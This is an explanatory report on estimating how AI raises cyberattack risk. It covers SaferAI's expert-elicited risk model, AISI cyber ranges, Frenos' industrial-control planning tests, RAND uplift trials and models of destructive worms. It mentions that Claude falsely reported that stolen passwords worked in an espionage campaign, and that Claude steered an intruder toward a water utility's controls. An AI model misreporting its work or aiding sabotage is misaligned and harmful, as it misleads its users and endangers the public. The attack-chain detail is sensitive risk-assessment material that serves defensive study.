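No known formula converts a benchmark score into a chance of breaking into a company, so the link rests on the judgement of nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 approached. For each factor, the experts had to imagine an AI system that could reliably solve a given task and everything easier, but usually failed at anything harder. The companion paper defines "reliably" as more than nine times out of ten. The experts then estimated how well the gangs would do with full access to that system.

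Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. Superforecasters then led an online discussion of the disagreements, and afterwards the experts estimated again on their own. This is a version of the Delphi method, which is meant to give experts the benefit of discussion without letting the most forceful person decide the answer.

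Each expert had to make 50 such estimates per round, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of ability, even though the authors skipped any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. Because this was slow, the authors asked human experts about only one scenario, the ransomware gangs.

Some of the answers suggest that the task was hard as well as long. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value three times lower, and another gave the same estimate for one factor at every level of AI ability. The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of gangs and the size of the damage, and this disagreement grew as the imagined AI became more capable.

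### Simulated experts

The estimates for the other eight scenarios came from an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instead of people. The model was prompted to answer as five different specialists, including a malware analyst, a network defender and a former intelligence analyst. One human expert then checked all the estimates for implausible values.

Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities for individual steps were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the factors multiply, these gaps compound, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times as large.

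The simulated experts also sometimes estimated less risk from a more capable AI system than from a weaker one, which contradicts the question they were asked. Both infrastructure scenarios rely on these simulated estimates. If the gap in the ransomware scenario carries over, their results are probably lower than human specialists would have given, but nobody has checked this for attacks on the grid.

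### Joining the estimates together

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows from each quantity to the ones it directly affects. Each quantity has a rule for how likely its possible values are, given the quantities that point to it. In another invented example, 70% of utilities patch their software promptly. Intruders get into 10% of these utilities and 40% of the others, so the overall chance of getting in is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40%, or 19%. If an analyst learns that a particular utility patches promptly, the network's estimate for that utility falls to 10%.

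In SaferAI's network, benchmark scores feed into estimates of the number of actors, the number of attempts, the success of each tactic and the damage. Changing a score changes those estimates and the total risk. An analyst can therefore estimate how a future model with a certain score would affect the risk, and a regulator could compare the result with a limit on acceptable harm.

The experts estimate the chance of each step given that the previous one worked. This matters because steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose half of all utilities are badly defended, and each of two steps works 90% of the time against them but 10% of the time against the other half. Each step then works 50% of the time on average, and multiplying those averages gives 25%. The true chance that both steps work is 41%, because an attacker who has passed the first step is probably inside a badly defended utility,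 where the second is likely to work too. Conditional estimates avoid this mistake, provided the experts really do assume that the attacker has got that far.

The last task is to work out how uncertain the total is. A curve fitted to each estimate shows how likely the different values are. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values to get one possible total. It repeats this 100,000 times, and the spread of the totals shows how uncertain the experts are. Using one expert at a time avoids mixing a pessimist's estimates with an optimist's.

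For the ransomware gangs with late-2025 AI, the simulated experts' estimates give a most likely total of about $103 million a year, with 5% of the totals below $9 million and 5% above $1.7 billion. With an AI system that can solve even the hardest selected tasks, the most likely total rises to about $196 million. That increase is small compared with the uncertainty about the level of risk.

### What the nine models showed

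| Attackers | Target | Attack | Expected harm with late-2025 AI, compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Small and medium-sized companies | Phishing, then altering invoices | Higher, with the largest increase |
| OC2 | Organisations with valuable data | Data theft using bought passwords, then extortion | Higher |
| OC2 | Small and medium-sized companies | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Higher |
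| OC3 | Banks, retailers and telecoms firms | Flooding services with traffic | Higher |
| OC3 | Small and medium-sized companies | Ransomware | Higher |
| OC3 | Large companies | Ransomware | Lower |
| OC4 | Regional electricity company | Sabotage, by way of the office network | Higher |
| OC4 | Electricity company serving several states | Sabotage, by way of the office network | Higher |
| OC5 | Weapons and aerospace manufacturer | Espionage with malware that keeps rewriting itself | Lower |

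Murray and colleagues stress that their results illustrate a method and are not forecasts. They also assume that every attacker has full use of the AI system, without safeguards. If safeguards hold back some attackers, the increase will be smaller.

The two decreases are odd, since attackers can always choose not to use a tool that gets in their way. The simulated experts reasoned that AI would cause friction for skilled groups and might mislead them. The paper also points to a statistical cause. It calculates the average for a quantity by adding the lowest value, the highest value and four times the most likely value, then dividing by six. A baseline with a most likely value of 10 and limits of 1 and 40 therefore has an average of 13.5. If a simulated expert agrees that 10 is most likely but gives limits of 5 and 15, the average drops to 10. The estimated risk falls by about a quarter even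 though the most likely value is unchanged. Some of the increases in the other seven scenarios may be too small for the same reason.

The size of the increase did not rise or fall steadily with the attackers' skill. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly improved their chances of success or increased the damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main driver, partly because the simulated experts expected more attacks to raise the risk of getting caught.

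The ATT&CK tactics that contributed most to the rise in the chance of success were initial access, execution, privilege escalation, lateral movement and impact, though the paper's summary lists only execution, impact and initial access. The ranking is uncertain because the same tactic helped attackers a great deal in one scenario and appeared to set them back in another.

The ransomware figures show how such gains compound. With the most capable AI considered, the most likely value rises from 60% to 77% for initial access, from 50% to 60% for execution, from 70% to 82% for privilege escalation, from 65% to 71% for lateral movement and from 80% to 84% for impact. Multiplying these by the values for the unchanged steps gives a chance of success of about 13%, double the baseline. Unlike the invented attack on a town's power, this chain has no single bottleneck, so AI can only improve it incrementally.

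### Two attacks on the grid

Both infrastructure scenarios involve a state-sponsored group at OC4 that wants to be able to cause a blackout during a future crisis. The group gets into an electricity company's office network through a zero-day flaw, crosses into OT and opens circuit breakers.

In the smaller scenario, the target is a regional American distribution company with about 500,000 customers. Tens of thousands of them lose power for between a few hours and a few days, with knock-on effects for hospitals, telecoms and factories. In the larger scenario, the company serves seven to nine million customers across several states. The attackers open breakers at about 30 substations at once and cut power to around a million customers, more than four times as many as in the Ukrainian attack of December 2015. They intend to cause billions of dollars in damage.

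As AI becomes more capable, the number of groups that attack large companies grows relative to the number that attack small ones, especially once the AI can solve the hardest benchmark tasks. The authors see this as a possible sign of "target uplift", where AI lets attackers take on bigger and better-defended victims. However, successful attacks per year rise less for large companies than for small ones, so the model suggests that most of the extra successes would come against smaller utilities.

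For the large company, the simulated experts expected a late turning point. They reasoned that the AI of 2025 could not help meaningfully with sophisticated exploits, but that a system able to solve all the benchmark tasks probably could write exploits that work in the real world. They therefore thought much of the danger depended on whether AI could write such exploits.

Both scenarios are about electricity. The paper groups hospitals with banks as "financially attractive" targets and does not model an attack on a water system. It counts harm only in dollars, so any deaths in a blackout add to the total only through their economic cost.

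### What newer systems have overtaken

The judgement that AI cannot meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits has been out of date since Claude Mythos, and the large-grid scenario treated such help as the point at which the danger grows. The results for an AI that solves all the benchmark tasks are therefore probably a better guide to the most capable systems of 2026 than the results labelled "state of the art", which describe late 2025.

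The claim that AI mostly hinders highly skilled attackers has become harder to defend, but nobody has refuted it. The spies behind GTG-1002, the 2025 espionage campaign, probably would not have given Claude most of the work if it had hindered them overall. But Claude falsely reported that some passwords worked, which is the kind of friction the simulated experts described, and the group's OC level is unknown, so we can learn little from the case about OC5 operations.

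Other judgements depend less on the AI. The simulated experts thought that properly separated networks would limit how far intruders could spread, however capable their tools were, and that ransom payments depended mainly on what the victim could afford. Better exploits may weaken the judgement about networks, since attackers can also exploit flaws in the equipment that separates them.

Once an AI model solves every task in the benchmarks, the method assigns it the highest risk level on the scale, and a much better model would get the same level. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks on which the AI models of 2025 still had plenty of room to improve, but their risk model will need harder ones as AI models approach full marks.

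### Why the authors kept the model simple

Murray and colleagues used ATT&CK tactics, which are general enough to fit many networks and cover both a simple fraud and a state operation. They also considered attack trees, which are diagrams of all the routes to a goal, with branches wherever the attacker has a choice. They rejected them for three reasons. A tree describes a particular network, and no single network can represent the variety of real ones. There is little data about success rates on specific network layouts. And a tree detailed enough to be realistic would need more expert estimates than anyone could collect.

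According to Murray and colleagues in the companion paper, finer steps are easier for experts to judge and easier to match with a benchmark. But each expert may picture a different way of carrying out a step, and the product of their answers may then not correspond to any real attack. The list of steps will also leave out some routes that an expert would have allowed for when judging the attack as a whole. It remains disputed whether this approach works better than asking experts for a single overall estimate.

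The tactics framework makes three simplifying assumptions of its own. The first is that **every step in the model is necessary**. To make this reasonable, the model leaves out steps that attackers can do without, such as keeping access after a restart. If either of two techniques can achieve a tactic, the model can combine their chances, so two independent techniques that each work half the time give a 75% chance of success. But it does not include whole alternative routes, so it underestimates the chances of an attacker who can switch routes.

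**Each step either succeeds or fails.** This keeps the number of estimates manageable, but it leaves out the damage done by attacks that fall short of their goal. A chain that requires intruders to reach OT, as in the infrastructure scenarios, would probably count the Colonial Pipeline attack as a failure that caused no harm.

**Each tactic has a single probability, however often the attackers use it.** Intruders may have to move from one computer to another many times, and may find it easier after the first time. Experts have to combine all of this into one number. They get fewer but harder questions, a deliberate trade-off that may make their answers worse.

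The method has a deeper problem with attacks that nobody carries out yet. The paper's example is unskilled hackers sabotaging a uranium processing plant. The baseline number of such attackers is zero, and any percentage increase leaves it at zero, so an analyst would have to guess from scratch how many would try once AI made it possible. The Monterrey intruder is a less extreme case. He turned to OT only at Claude's prompting, so a baseline of people trying to sabotage water systems would not have included him.

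## What do tests of AI systems show about the help they give attackers?

Murray and colleagues had to ask experts to imagine what a system with a given Cybench or BountyBench score could do for a gang. Other researchers have tried to measure directly whether an AI system can carry out an attack by itself, whether it makes a person better at attacking, and whether either would work against a real, defended network. These are separate questions because a model that breaks into a simulated company may be little use to someone who cannot set it up, and a person who solves practice problems with its help may get caught at once by a real security team.

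### What a system can do by itself

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's suite has 95 short tasks in four difficulty tiers, covering skills such as reverse engineering, cryptography and breaking into websites. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed such tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In a later comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes this gap as within the margin of error.

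To follow the trend, AISI rates each task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. It uses a model's successes and failures to estimate the longest task the model would complete 80% of the time. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* At the newer rate the length grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with about 2.8-fold at the earlier rate. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

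Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed far above both trends. AISI cannot measure how far above, because its tasks are too short. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the length of task they can complete.

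Human time is also an imperfect measure of how difficult a task is for AI. AI systems struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and they easily complete others that people find hard. A model that completes AISI's 12-hour tasks may therefore not be able to do every task that takes a hacker 12 hours.

An attack on a company requires many such tasks in the right order. To test whether models can do this, AISI built cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model can try an attack safely. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from first scouting to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial system.

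| Model | "The Last Ones": attempts that finished | "Cooling Tower": attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step test. In ten attempts in April, it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Finishing is much harder than getting most of the way because the chances of success at each step multiply. If all the steps were equally hard, a model would need to succeed at each one about 96% of the time to finish three attempts in ten, and about 98% of the time to finish six in ten.

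The improvement between April and May came from a later version, or checkpoint, of the same model, so a risk estimate can go out of date without a new product launch. But ten attempts are a small sample. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least this much almost one time in five by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation because the newer version also finished "Cooling Tower".

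By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were coming close to completing all 32 steps, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The article reports that a full-length run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 costs about $85. That is far less than 20 hours of an expert's time would cost, though neither of these older models could finish the attack.

Results also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* reports that only one of 18 models tested could carry out a whole attack. It argues that standard benchmarks miss much of what models can do, because better attack software can greatly increase their abilities. Booz Allen, a US government contractor, has a commercial reason to argue this because it sells AI and cybersecurity services. But AISI also accepts that its own tests understate what models can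 do, because it uses a simple set-up to compare them over time.

### Tests on industrial systems

"Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the part of the range that simulates ordinary IT, so AISI pointed out that its failure was little evidence of how well it could attack operational technology (OT). The newer checkpoint completed the attack three times, which no model had done before.

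In Monterrey, Claude found the gateway to the water utility's controls but could not get through it. "Cooling Tower" suggests that later models may sometimes get past such barriers. However, it covers only one simulated site, and AISI gave the model a foothold in the network at the start, with nobody defending it. A seven-step exercise can also test only a little of the plant knowledge a real attacker would need.

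The security firm Frenos published a much larger study in October 2026, mainly about planning attacks. Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to work out the steps towards a set goal. Of the 16,980 tests, 13,884 were single decisions, 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan and 576 were simulated runs.

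The three best models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models did so in only 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model reached 36.2% and the best American one 5.2%, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026).

A workable plan in this test is far from a successful attack. Frenos supplied the information about the targets, which a real attacker would have to gather. Yeni Şafak notes that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. Frenos stressed that it had not shown that AI could choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction. The press accounts give no rate for completed attacks, but it must be much lower than 90% if planning is the easy part.

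Frenos has not named the models, so other researchers cannot check the results. This also makes the low scores hard to interpret, because a model may fail to produce a plan through lack of ability or because its safeguards stop it. Lack of ability is the more likely reason for the 5.2%. Yeni Şafak links the gap between commercial and open-weight models to gaps in safeguards, but weaker safeguards should make a model refuse less often and so score higher.

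The firm also has a commercial reason to present the 90% figure as alarming, because it sells security. It used the findings to urge operators to separate their networks, restrict remote access and monitor more closely. But some of the likely errors would understate what the models can do. Harry Thomas, the firm's chief technology officer, told Sabin that the researchers used a fairly simple set-up and better tools could have improved the models' performance.

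### Does AI make people better attackers?

The ideal test of uplift is a randomised trial, which assigns access to AI by chance so that the two groups are otherwise alike. AISI commissioned one from RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave 157 people a series of hacking challenges, half of them with AI tools and half without. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants were novices and people with technical skills, but not expert hackers.

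The challenges formed three attack chains. Almost nobody completed the harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Most of the gains were too small to be statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced them.

The trial was too small for its insignificant result to show that AI made no difference. If half of the participants were novices, about 40 novices had AI and about 40 did not, and a comparison between groups that small could easily miss a real gain of 18 points. The trial is better evidence about the harder chains, where the chatbots of 2025 clearly did not turn unskilled people into capable attackers.

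AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI gave people some basic skills or enough encouragement to keep going. This matters for threat models because more people could try an attack, even if few finish. Novices who finished a challenge took less than half as long with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, though these differences were also not statistically significant. If AI helped some weaker participants finish who would otherwise have given up, their slower times would make the measured gain in speed smaller than the real one.

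The models refused at least one request from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured uplift from models with safeguards, and a model without them might have helped more. Determined users can also hide their intent by splitting an attack into harmless-looking requests. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, tests whether models will help with such requests, using eight attacks that an unskilled person might try. The benchmark has no human participants, so it can show whether a model will provide the pieces of an attack, but not whether a novice could put them together.

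An earlier experiment, reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), also found small and uncertain effects. Researchers at Meta asked novices and experienced hackers to work through a four-phase attack, with and without an AI model. Novices completed a total of 39 phases with AI and 32 without, a gain of 22%, while experienced hackers completed 6% fewer phases with AI. Neither difference was significant, and no novice finished all four phases within an hour. The researchers warned that the study's design might have biased the comparison.

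Hacking competitions give larger samples but less reliable comparisons. In November 2025, 120 teams using AI and 958 without it attempted at least one challenge in a 72-hour contest run by the training company Hack The Box, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high overall, but only 1.7 times as high among the top 5% of teams, according to Channel Insider's *Hack the Box*. Some weaker teams were 12.5% slower with AI because they got stuck in loops they could not recognise.

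Hack The Box describes this as a controlled comparison, but the teams entered as AI teams or human teams rather than being randomly assigned. Teams that had already built AI agents may have been more skilled or more committed. The company also sells training, so it benefits from the conclusion that businesses should invest in both AI and skilled people.

The gains also differ by task. *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), a study of reverse engineering from the French research institute EURECOM, found that AI brought novices up to experts' level in understanding what a program does. AI was least useful for finding vulnerabilities, where false alarms harmed people's trust and performance. The study predates Mythos, so it probably now understates how useful AI is for finding vulnerabilities.

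### When the person no longer needs to be good

The RAND trial measured people using chatbots. By April 2026, AI agents could run commands and correct their own mistakes, so *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on the same challenges, using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20, including challenges that people with some cybersecurity background had failed to solve when given eight hours and an AI chatbot.

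The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and intervened only when a process hung. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same. This is plausible, but they did not test it with novices, and the trial had shown how easily novices get stuck at the start. One run also had an unfair advantage, because the model built on progress a different model had already made on the target. Sperisen and colleagues point out that this could happen in the real world if a victim only partly repairs the damage from an earlier break-in.

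Analysts should estimate uplift differently depending on how much of the work the AI does. If a chatbot advises and a person acts, the result depends heavily on the person's skill. If an agent does nearly all the work, tests of the AI alone are a good guide to what an unskilled user can achieve, at least until something unusual goes wrong. RAND's challenges covered networks, operating systems and software flaws, so the results apply more directly to a utility's office systems than to its pumps.

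### Would it work on a defended network?

AISI's ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended company's network because nobody monitors them, they lack the usual defensive tools, and a model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. An agent can therefore try many easily detected actions until one works, while a real intruder might lose access after the first few. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but AISI cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

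This limitation matters less for some infrastructure. A large power company may have staff monitoring its network around the clock, but for a small waterworks without a security team, a test with no defenders may be fairly realistic. The attackers who hit water systems in the summer of 2026 got in through controllers that utilities had left open to the internet.

AISI also tested models on its own live systems. It reports that several of them found and exploited critical flaws that nobody had discovered before, and that the most capable combined several flaws to move through the network and reach data they should not have been able to see. The models' ability therefore carries over beyond puzzles. But some of the models worked from AISI's source code, which an outside attacker would not normally have, and this method also produced the most unreliable reports. AISI's engineers checked the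 findings, and an attacker without such staff would waste more time on false leads.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts some sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to the idea that a high score leads directly to disaster. It is weaker evidence that the risk is unchanged, because attackers need time to adopt a new tool, safeguards block some misuse, and few people want to cause a catastrophe.

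Tests with people or software actively defending the target would give a better answer. Sperisen and colleagues recommend such tests but warn that they are much more complex and expensive, and that the results would depend on how good the defenders were. AISI has said it is building ranges with active defences. A realistic test would also give the defenders AI. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) found that non-experts became significantly better at spotting intrusions when working with language models.

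### From capability to risk

Even a test on a defended network would not show whether anyone would use the ability or how much damage they would do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a high score covers only part of what a risk assessment needs, though researchers often treat it as direct evidence of risk. An assessment has to identify a hazard and estimate how often it will occur and what its consequences will be. A benchmark identifies a hazard and gives some information about how often it might occur, since attackers are more likely to use a tool that works.

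The two authors, who worked at the technology company Cisco, list four things that affect whether attackers adopt a tool: whether it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets at once, is easy to use, and helps them avoid detection. The harm then depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it brings in new attackers.

Their main example is phishing. Language models write convincing phishing emails, but the FBI did not see a notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT. A separate industry count of phishing fell sharply that March, and the group that keeps it attributed the drop to the closure of a service offering free web addresses. If so, scammers may have been limited by the supply of web addresses rather than by the quality of their writing, and a test of email writing would have measured an ability they did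 not lack.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested their approach on AI assistants. They wrote 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask, phrased without any sign of bad intent, and put them to three leading models of 2024. The models answered at least 90% of the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 were right a little over half the time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro a third of the time. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk moderate, because the assistants mostly sped up known methods and users still needed technical knowledge to benefit.

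Critics could reply that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, so researchers should test widely and treat the results as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their list of factors is probably incomplete, but argue that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. Later events partly support the objection. In early 2025 Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote that AI assistance did not let complete novices carry out whole attacks, and little more than a year later RAND's agents needed almost no expertise to solve its challenges. But they had also warned that tools automating the work after a break-in could raise the risk considerably, particularly if the tools were freely available. Their method still works, although their conclusion applied to the chatbots of the time.

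A month after that paper, Google DeepMind published a framework that addresses the same gap, though without mentioning that paper's critique. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) base their choice of tests on what real attackers do. They examined over 12,000 cases in which people tried to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's records of past incidents, and selected seven common types of attack, such as phishing, malware and zero-day attacks.

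For each type, they used incident data and interviews with experts to find the steps that took attackers the most time, effort and knowledge. They test AI on these steps, which they call bottlenecks, to estimate how much it would reduce the cost of the whole attack. Suppose an operation costs $100,000, of which $60,000 goes on developing an exploit and $10,000 on writing phishing emails. AI that halves the cost of the emails saves 5%, while AI that halves the cost of the exploit saves 30%. This meaning of "bottleneck" differs slightly from the one used when multiplying the steps' chances of success, where the bottleneck is the step most likely to fail. The most expensive step may not be the least reliable one, so an analyst should check for both.

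Rodriguez and colleagues tried the framework on Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 50 unpublished challenges so that the model could not have seen the answers in training. It solved 11. It did best at operational security, which includes avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible, with a success rate of 40%. Its success rate at exploiting vulnerabilities was 6.25%, often because it fell back on generic strategies. The researchers concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers work faster and do more, rather than giving them breakthrough abilities. That result is out of date because exploit writing, where Gemini did worst, improved sharply with Mythos.

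The framework addresses part of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's criticism, because cost is one of the main reasons attackers adopt a tool. It does less to estimate harm, which mostly affects the choice of attacks in the basket. The published results are mainly success rates on challenges, so converting them into hours or dollars saved still takes judgement.

The choice of which attacks to study is a bigger problem for infrastructure. Rodriguez and colleagues favour attacks that are common and that AI seems likely to help with, but sabotage of industrial equipment is rare. Their paper mentions Stuxnet only as an example of a zero-day attack. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that researchers study realistic attacks on valuable targets, including industrial control systems. Combining the two approaches would mean finding out what resources attackers now need to cross from an office network into OT and to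 learn how a particular plant works, then measuring how much an AI system reduces them.

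## How do the number, skill and willingness of attackers change the risk?

If AI enables more people to carry out an attack, the risk rises only if some of them want to. Halstead and Righetti quantify both ability and willingness for data-destroying worms. Their estimates leave out sabotage of physical equipment, but worms of this kind have already disrupted hospitals, shipping and telecoms.

### The worms of 2017

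WannaCry, which North Korea released on 12 May 2017, encrypted files on about 230,000 computers within hours and demanded a ransom. It hit hospitals in England's National Health Service and infected 90% of the systems of Telefónica, the Spanish telecoms company. NotPetya, which Russia released on 27 June, infected roughly 670,000 computers. It encrypted almost every Windows machine in one group of Ukrainian hospitals and infected all those in an American hospital network. It also nearly erased all the data of the shipping company Maersk, but one backup server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline shortly before the attack.

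Russia meant NotPetya to damage Ukraine. The worm got in through accounting software that 80% of Ukrainian firms used, and it reached other countries because some foreign companies had the same software in their Ukrainian offices. It also hit many Russian companies. Hospitals and shipping companies run the same office software as everyone else, so a worm can disable them even if its makers didn't intend to target them.

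Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused $1–4 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. For NotPetya they rely mainly on a study by Crosignani and colleagues, who found that eight victims lost $1.8 billion and that companies further down their supply chains lost $7.3 billion in revenue. The true cost could be lower, since rivals probably picked up some of the lost sales, or higher, since the study leaves out governments and Ukrainian companies. None of these figures includes harm to patients.

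### How many attackers there are, and what they can do

Halstead and Righetti use RAND's five-level scale to sort attackers by the most demanding operation each can mount, and count a whole state as one attacker. The head counts in the table come from their survey. The three percentages in each cell are Halstead and Righetti's median estimate, the median expert's and the median superforecaster's, each for a 12-month period.

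| Level | Number of actors | Could write an elite exploit | Could build the rest of the worm | At least one actor willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | About 1 million | 0 / 0 / 0% | 1 / 0 / 1% | 99 / 90 / 99% |
| OC2 | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5% | 8 / 0 / 7% | 85 / 85 / 99% |
| OC3 | 100–1,000 | 6 / 1 / 25% | 33 / 5 / 50% | 4 / 60 / 90% |
| OC4 | 10–50 | 33 / 27 / 70% | 100 / 55 / 95% | 4 / 57 / 18% |
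| OC5 | About 5 | 95 / 94 / 95% | 100 / 98 / 99% | 3 / 35 / 5% |

The five most capable states can almost certainly build such a worm already, so AI can add little to their ability. The tens of thousands of individual professional hackers at OC2 almost certainly include someone who would release one, but at present they can't write the exploit. AI that gave them this skill would remove the main thing holding them back. A similar gain at OC4 would help a few dozen actors at most, and they have more to lose from releasing a worm.

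### From attackers to dollars

For each level, the model multiplies the chance that its actors are capable by the chance that at least one of them is willing. The result, p, is the chance of an attack from that level in a given year. The model then combines the five levels:

chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

expected damage = chance of at least one attack × damage

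Each bracket is the chance of no attack from one level, so their product is the chance of no attack at all. Adding the five chances of attack would count a year with attacks from several levels more than once.

With the paper's median estimates, OC4 contributes 33% × 100% × 4%, or about 1.3%, and OC5 contributes 95% × 100% × 3%, or about 2.9%. The other levels add almost nothing, so the chance of an attack is roughly 4% a year. If an attack did $40 billion of damage, the expected damage would be about $1.7 billion a year.

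The model covers only the first major attack. Defenders might then improve their security, or other attackers might copy the idea, but Halstead and Righetti considered both effects too difficult to model.

A future worm could do far more damage than those of 2017. Before encrypting a computer, WannaCry checked a nonsense web address and stopped if it led to a live page. A researcher registered the address seven hours into the attack. Infections had been doubling about every 1.2 hours until then, and about 400 million computers ran older versions of Windows that the exploit worked on.

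Extending that growth for 13 more hours gives a figure of almost $4 trillion in damage. Halstead and Righetti think this is far too high, because victims would disconnect their machines and because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have stopped work. Scenarios from Lloyd's, the insurance market, put the damage at $85–193 billion. Halstead and Righetti use $150 billion as a rough upper limit and $10 billion as a lower one, though they allow for damage as low as $1 billion when they run the survey answers through the model.

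### Why the exploit is the hard part

The strongest evidence comes from the leak of EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. Analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) spent nearly a year finding the flaw and writing the exploit, which the agency then used secretly for at least five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole EternalBlue and published it on 14 April 2017, a month after Microsoft had issued a patch. The WannaCry worm used it four weeks later, and NotPetya used it about six weeks after that. They are the only major worms since 2009 in the dataset that Halstead and Righetti use.

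North Korea and Russia may have used leaked exploits because they couldn't write such exploits themselves. Or they may have had some of their own and been saving them for espionage, in which case they lost little by using the leaked ones, which patches would soon make worthless. It isn't clear which explanation is right, but North Korea was probably less likely than Russia to have its own. In either case, such exploits were scarce even for states.

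Prices also suggest that few people can write elite exploits. Brokers who buy exploits for governments pay $1–7 million for an elite one. If thousands of individual hackers could write them, the supply would be huge and the price would collapse. By contrast, the ransomware or wiping component of a worm like WannaCry sells for about $1,000, and the other software was free.

The cost of writing an exploit is harder to establish than its selling price. Halstead and Righetti estimate that EternalBlue cost between $182,000 and $910,000 in 2012 dollars, depending on whether one person or five worked on it, and excluding any failed attempts. Even the lower figure is more than 18 times the $10,000 budget of an OC2 operation, and an attacker today would probably need to chain three or four exploits to get the same control.

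The project also used an AI model to analyse Google's list of zero-day exploits that investigators had caught in use. The model found about four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025 alone. Their makers were the United States and its allies, commercial spyware companies, and one hacker, Orange Tsai, who has won numerous competitions. Nobody outside the project has checked the analysis, and it can't include exploits that remain secret. But attacks by ordinary criminals using such exploits for extortion or destruction would probably have become public, so their absence from the list is some evidence that none occurred.

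### What the leak failed to unleash

Anyone could download EternalBlue after 14 April 2017, and it took several months for most users to install the patch. If getting the exploit had been the only obstacle, some lone hacker should have released a destructive worm in that time. None is known to have done so on a large scale, and states carried out both of the major attacks that followed.

This suggests that the rest of the work was also hard. Even North Korea's worm contained many errors, although the researcher who stopped it thinks it may have escaped before it was finished. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry, excluding the exploit, took between three months and two years of one person's time. The exploit is probably the largest obstacle for an OC2 hacker, but a hacker who already had it could still face a substantial one.

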